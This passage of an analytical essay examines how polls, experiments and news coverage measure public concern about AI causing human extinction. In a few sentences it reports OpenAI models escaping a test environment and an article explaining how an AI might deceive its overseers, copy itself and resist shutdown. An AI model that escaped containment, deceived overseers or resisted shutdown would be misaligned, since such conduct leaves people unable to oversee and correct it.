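The same reasoning would show that pollsters invented the fear of losing a job to AI, since that worry has a similar gap.

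There is some evidence that fear of unemployment shows up in many places besides polls while fear of AI extinction doesn't. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low between August 2021 and September 2025, with a small peak when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023. But few worried people would type that exact phrase, and someone can worry about a danger for years without looking it up. Some people probably form the worry when a pollster asks and others already had it, but nobody has measured how many are in each group.

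A worry prompted by a question can also be justified. A driver who has never thought about the brakes may start to worry when a mechanic asks how old they are, but how the worry began doesn't show whether the brakes are safe.

### Following the worries people name

In the UCL survey of AI researchers, only about 3% named existential risk as their main worry, while many named misuse, misinformation and jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers and researchers should stop speculating about future risks and work on those "already of clear public concern". This conclusion depends on the unstated premise that the worries people name most often are the ones that most deserve attention.

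People's main worries are a poor guide to how much harm a danger could do. Few homeowners would name fire as their main worry about their house, but building codes rightly devote many pages to it. AI researchers can likewise take extinction seriously without naming it first. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports one question from the 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. If the 5% covered only extinction, the expected loss would be about 400 million lives.

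O'Donovan and colleagues don't trust those forecasts. They object that the 2023 survey treated researchers as having privileged access to the relevant knowledge, and that an organization focused on existential risk ran it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who puts the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10% to 20%, is nearly as skeptical of such numbers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him telling CNN that anyone who estimates them is "just making a wild guess".

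This reply weakens the expected-loss calculation, but it also weakens the UCL team's argument. The team calls its 3% figure a "corrective" to the focus on long-term risks. If researchers have no special insight into whether AI will kill everyone, the fact that few of them mention extinction is no reason to revise estimates of the danger.

A better, democratic defense of the recommendation is that governments should work on what worries the people they govern, whatever experts think. But what people say they want depends on the question a pollster asks. In 2023, 59% of American adults agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A policymaker who set that result aside in favor of open-ended answers would need a reason to think that what comes to mind first is a better guide to what people want from government. There may be such a reason, since the issues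 voters name themselves seem to predict their votes better, but the UCL survey doesn't provide it. O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading too much into their results.

### Crowding out present harms

The case for moving discussion away from extinction is stronger if the topic distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, made this complaint and urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

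In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in three experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Randomly assigned groups read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

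The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the average ratings.

| Rating | Scale | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| The same | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| The same | 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
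| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first row and the +0.18 remain statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi correct for the many tests they ran. People who read about extinction became somewhat more worried about it, and in most comparisons their worries about present harms stayed the same or rose a little.

The exception is the May drop of 0.42 points in the expected impact of immediate harms, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The drop did not appear in the larger June experiment. A rough calculation from the published p-value gives a 95% range of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the June result, so the usual effect is unlikely to be a drop as large as May's.

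These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or misinformation, at least in the short run. They are weaker evidence about whether extinction draws attention away from those harms, because participants rated each kind of harm separately instead of choosing between them. Most people name only one or two worries in an open-ended survey, so they could mention extinction in place of another worry even if their concern about both had risen. Critics also worry about how lawmakers and funders spend their time and money, which opinion surveys can't measure.

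### Jobs and children as campaign themes

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. They argue that these subjects are more likely to move people to act, that governments won't regulate AI properly without public pressure, and that rules won by campaigning on everyday harms can also reduce catastrophic risks.

Their main evidence for the first premise is a test of 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions, each of which showed four random messages and asked for the most and least compelling. The aim was to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. Jobs came first, followed by children. Weapons of mass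 destruction did moderately well, and existential risk did worst.

The abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics", but the results section reports that it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance probably doesn't explain the ranking, but the wording might. One message about an AI therapist did badly enough to pull down the average for the whole mental health theme, and a different set of three messages on extinction could have done better or worse. Separating weapons from existential risk also matters, because an engineered plague is one way AI could help kill everyone.

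This kind of test also only ranks themes, so one has to come last even if every message would persuade people to act. Choosing a message in an online survey is also much easier than calling a politician. The researchers' own focus groups give another reason for doubt, because participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own work with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

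The second source of evidence is a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Of those surveyed, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. But Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in various polls, including this one, are concerned about losing control of AI. Judged by these percentages alone, loss of control looks as promising a theme as the two they recommend.

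It also matters who did the research. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that describes itself in *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) as "dedicated to making responsible AI a human priority". The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Their paper starts from the view that the public needs to be mobilized, and the foundation had already published a report in July 2025 about AI making people's lives worse in deeply personal ways. The October test therefore checked a strategy that the foundation had largely chosen. But Trippenbach and colleagues accept that the extinction risk is real, so they had no obvious motive to make that theme look weak.

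Later evidence weakens the first premise. In August 2026, American focus groups took a warning of catastrophe more seriously after hearing how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment. This suggests that a warning about extinction can be concrete if it starts from a real event. Campaigners would be unwise to rely on a ranking from October 2025 without repeating the test.

The third premise has the least support. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest, for example, that suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety testing and independent audits, which would also help with larger dangers. They admit that governments might stop at age limits and parental controls. A campaign about children could then succeed completely without reducing the risk of extinction.

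### Dread and the unknown

Another argument is that fear of extinction by AI is a known kind of bias, because people overrate hazards that are dreadful and unfamiliar, and extinction by AI is both.

The premise about hazards comes from research that the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began in the 1970s. They asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on characteristics such as how new, controllable and deadly each one seemed. Two dimensions, dread and the unknown, accounted for most of the differences between hazards. A hazard high in dread seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and threatens people who never agreed to it. A hazard high on the unknown dimension seems new and hard to observe, with delayed effects that science doesn't yet understand. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted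 it regulated. Experts' ratings followed expected deaths more closely. In one comparison of 30 hazards, a group of students and a group of League of Women Voters members both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th.

AI killing everyone does not top people's lists of worries about AI, although it is hard to think of a hazard that should score higher on both dimensions. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, fewer people were concerned about the end of the human race than about any of the other 15 effects. Hoes and Gilardi's participants also rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones. Dread may still make people more concerned about extinction than they would otherwise be, but not enough to put it ahead of deepfakes.

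The low number of unprompted mentions doesn't show whether people dread extinction. Slovic's participants rated hazards that researchers had chosen, so his findings don't predict which hazards people will bring up themselves. People could seldom think about extinction but dread it whenever a pollster mentions it, in which case few would bring it up unprompted but many would agree that it worries them when asked.

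Other biases would make people underrate the danger. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, and there are no examples of human extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people also avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of these effects for AI. Still, anyone who discounts public fear as a product of dread has to explain why dread outweighs these biases.

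Showing that people overrate a risk requires an independent estimate of it. Experts on nuclear power had accident records and engineering studies, but the nearest equivalents for AI extinction are the forecasts that Hinton calls guesses. Compared with those forecasts, the public doesn't look especially alarmed. In the Existential Risk Observatory's first experiment, participants who had not yet read anything put the chance of extinction from AI within a century at 13.5% on average, slightly below the AI researchers' average of 16.2%. The comparison is rough because the researchers' question also covered permanent disempowerment and had no time limit. The AI researchers could also share the public's biases.

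Slovic thought that ordinary people took account of things a count of deaths leaves out, such as whether those at risk had any choice. He therefore did not regard public fears as simple mistakes.

### News coverage and understanding

The share of the Existential Risk Observatory's respondents who name AI as a likely cause of extinction has risen from 7% to 34%. People can name AI because of a recent headline, without understanding why it might be so dangerous, so the rise doesn't show that public understanding has grown.

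In the April 2023 experiment by the Existential Risk Observatory, a single news item raised participants' average concern by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and their average estimate of the probability of extinction by about 4 to 11 percentage points. Even a Fox News video about the White House's response to concerns about AI raised that estimate by about 8 percentage points. Some participants may have been trying to give the expected answer, but probably few had mastered a new argument in a few minutes.

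Similar warnings from AI researchers who resign can reach audiences of very different sizes. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the audiences for three such departures on the social network X.

| Who resigned | Date | Views of the post |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, from OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, from Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
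| Jacob Coxon, from Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 100 million within days |

The difference is enormous, even allowing for people who saw a post more than once. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell".

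Lichtenberg offers two explanations for the reaction. One is that American opinion had turned against data centers in February and March, so people were already angry when they heard a warning about AI companies. The other is an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a belief seems more plausible each time people hear it, whatever the evidence. Lichtenberg notes that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. An open-ended survey that September would probably have recorded many more mentions of extinction, but the increase would not have shown whether the warning was right or whether people had followed the reasoning.

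Many people learned that month that experts were frightened. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic after millions discovered that leading researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. It compares the effect to hearing Boeing's head of safety announce, before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. A passenger could sensibly get off the plane without knowing anything about engineering. In the same way, people can reasonably take AI risk more seriously because experts do, but a survey that counts mentions can't distinguish this trust in experts from an understanding of the risk.

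News coverage can also improve people's understanding of the danger. The Axios article explained how an AI system might deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist being shut down, and some readers must have learned from it. To find out how many, a pollster could ask everyone who names AI to explain how it would cause extinction, then repeat the survey in a month with little news on the subject. So far, people who volunteer an explanation have usually given only one part of the argument.

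September's events can't explain the rise to 34%, because the Observatory had published that figure by August 19. Earlier news might explain it. In July, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for pacing AI development.

Coverage may not explain the whole series, however. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026) describes a public that had moved on from the subject and started using AI to plan children's birthday parties. Yet the share of the Observatory's respondents who named AI rose from 15% in April 2024 to 24% in December 2025. If public discussion had died down, people's own experience of more capable AI might have contributed to the rise. A monthly count of news stories would be better evidence of whether it had died down than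 one writer's impression.

More mentions in answer to a question about extinction also do not necessarily mean that AI has become a leading public concern. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. In April 2024, 1% of answers concerned the advancement of computers and technology (Gallup, 2024). The figure was still 1% in August and September 2026 (Gallup, *Most Important Problem*). The question's wording favors immediate national problems, as the experiments on climate change showed, so it would miss a good deal of worry about AI. Gallup lists its September survey under September 1, before Coxon's warning, so the figure may not reflect the reaction to it.

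### From attention to the size of the risk

A low count alone does not show that the risk of extinction is small. That conclusion also requires that people who leave extinction out of their answers think it unlikely, and that their judgment is a reliable guide to the real danger. The first assumption is false for many people, since far more voters say AI is likely to cause extinction than bring it up themselves. The second would be hard to defend even for experts, whose estimates differ too much to all be reliable. According to Axios, the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of catastrophe at 99.99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

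A rising count would indicate a growing risk only if the people who newly mention extinction were responding to evidence about AI itself, and weighing it well, instead of repeating what they had seen that week. Some of them probably are. But a researcher who could establish this would already have the evidence about AI, and could estimate the risk from that without counting mentions.

Evidence about the size of the risk concerns what AI systems can do and whether anyone can control them. For example, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. Hubinger said in September that Anthropic had no plan for keeping a superintelligent system under human control. Whether either statement is true does not depend on how many people mention extinction to pollsters.
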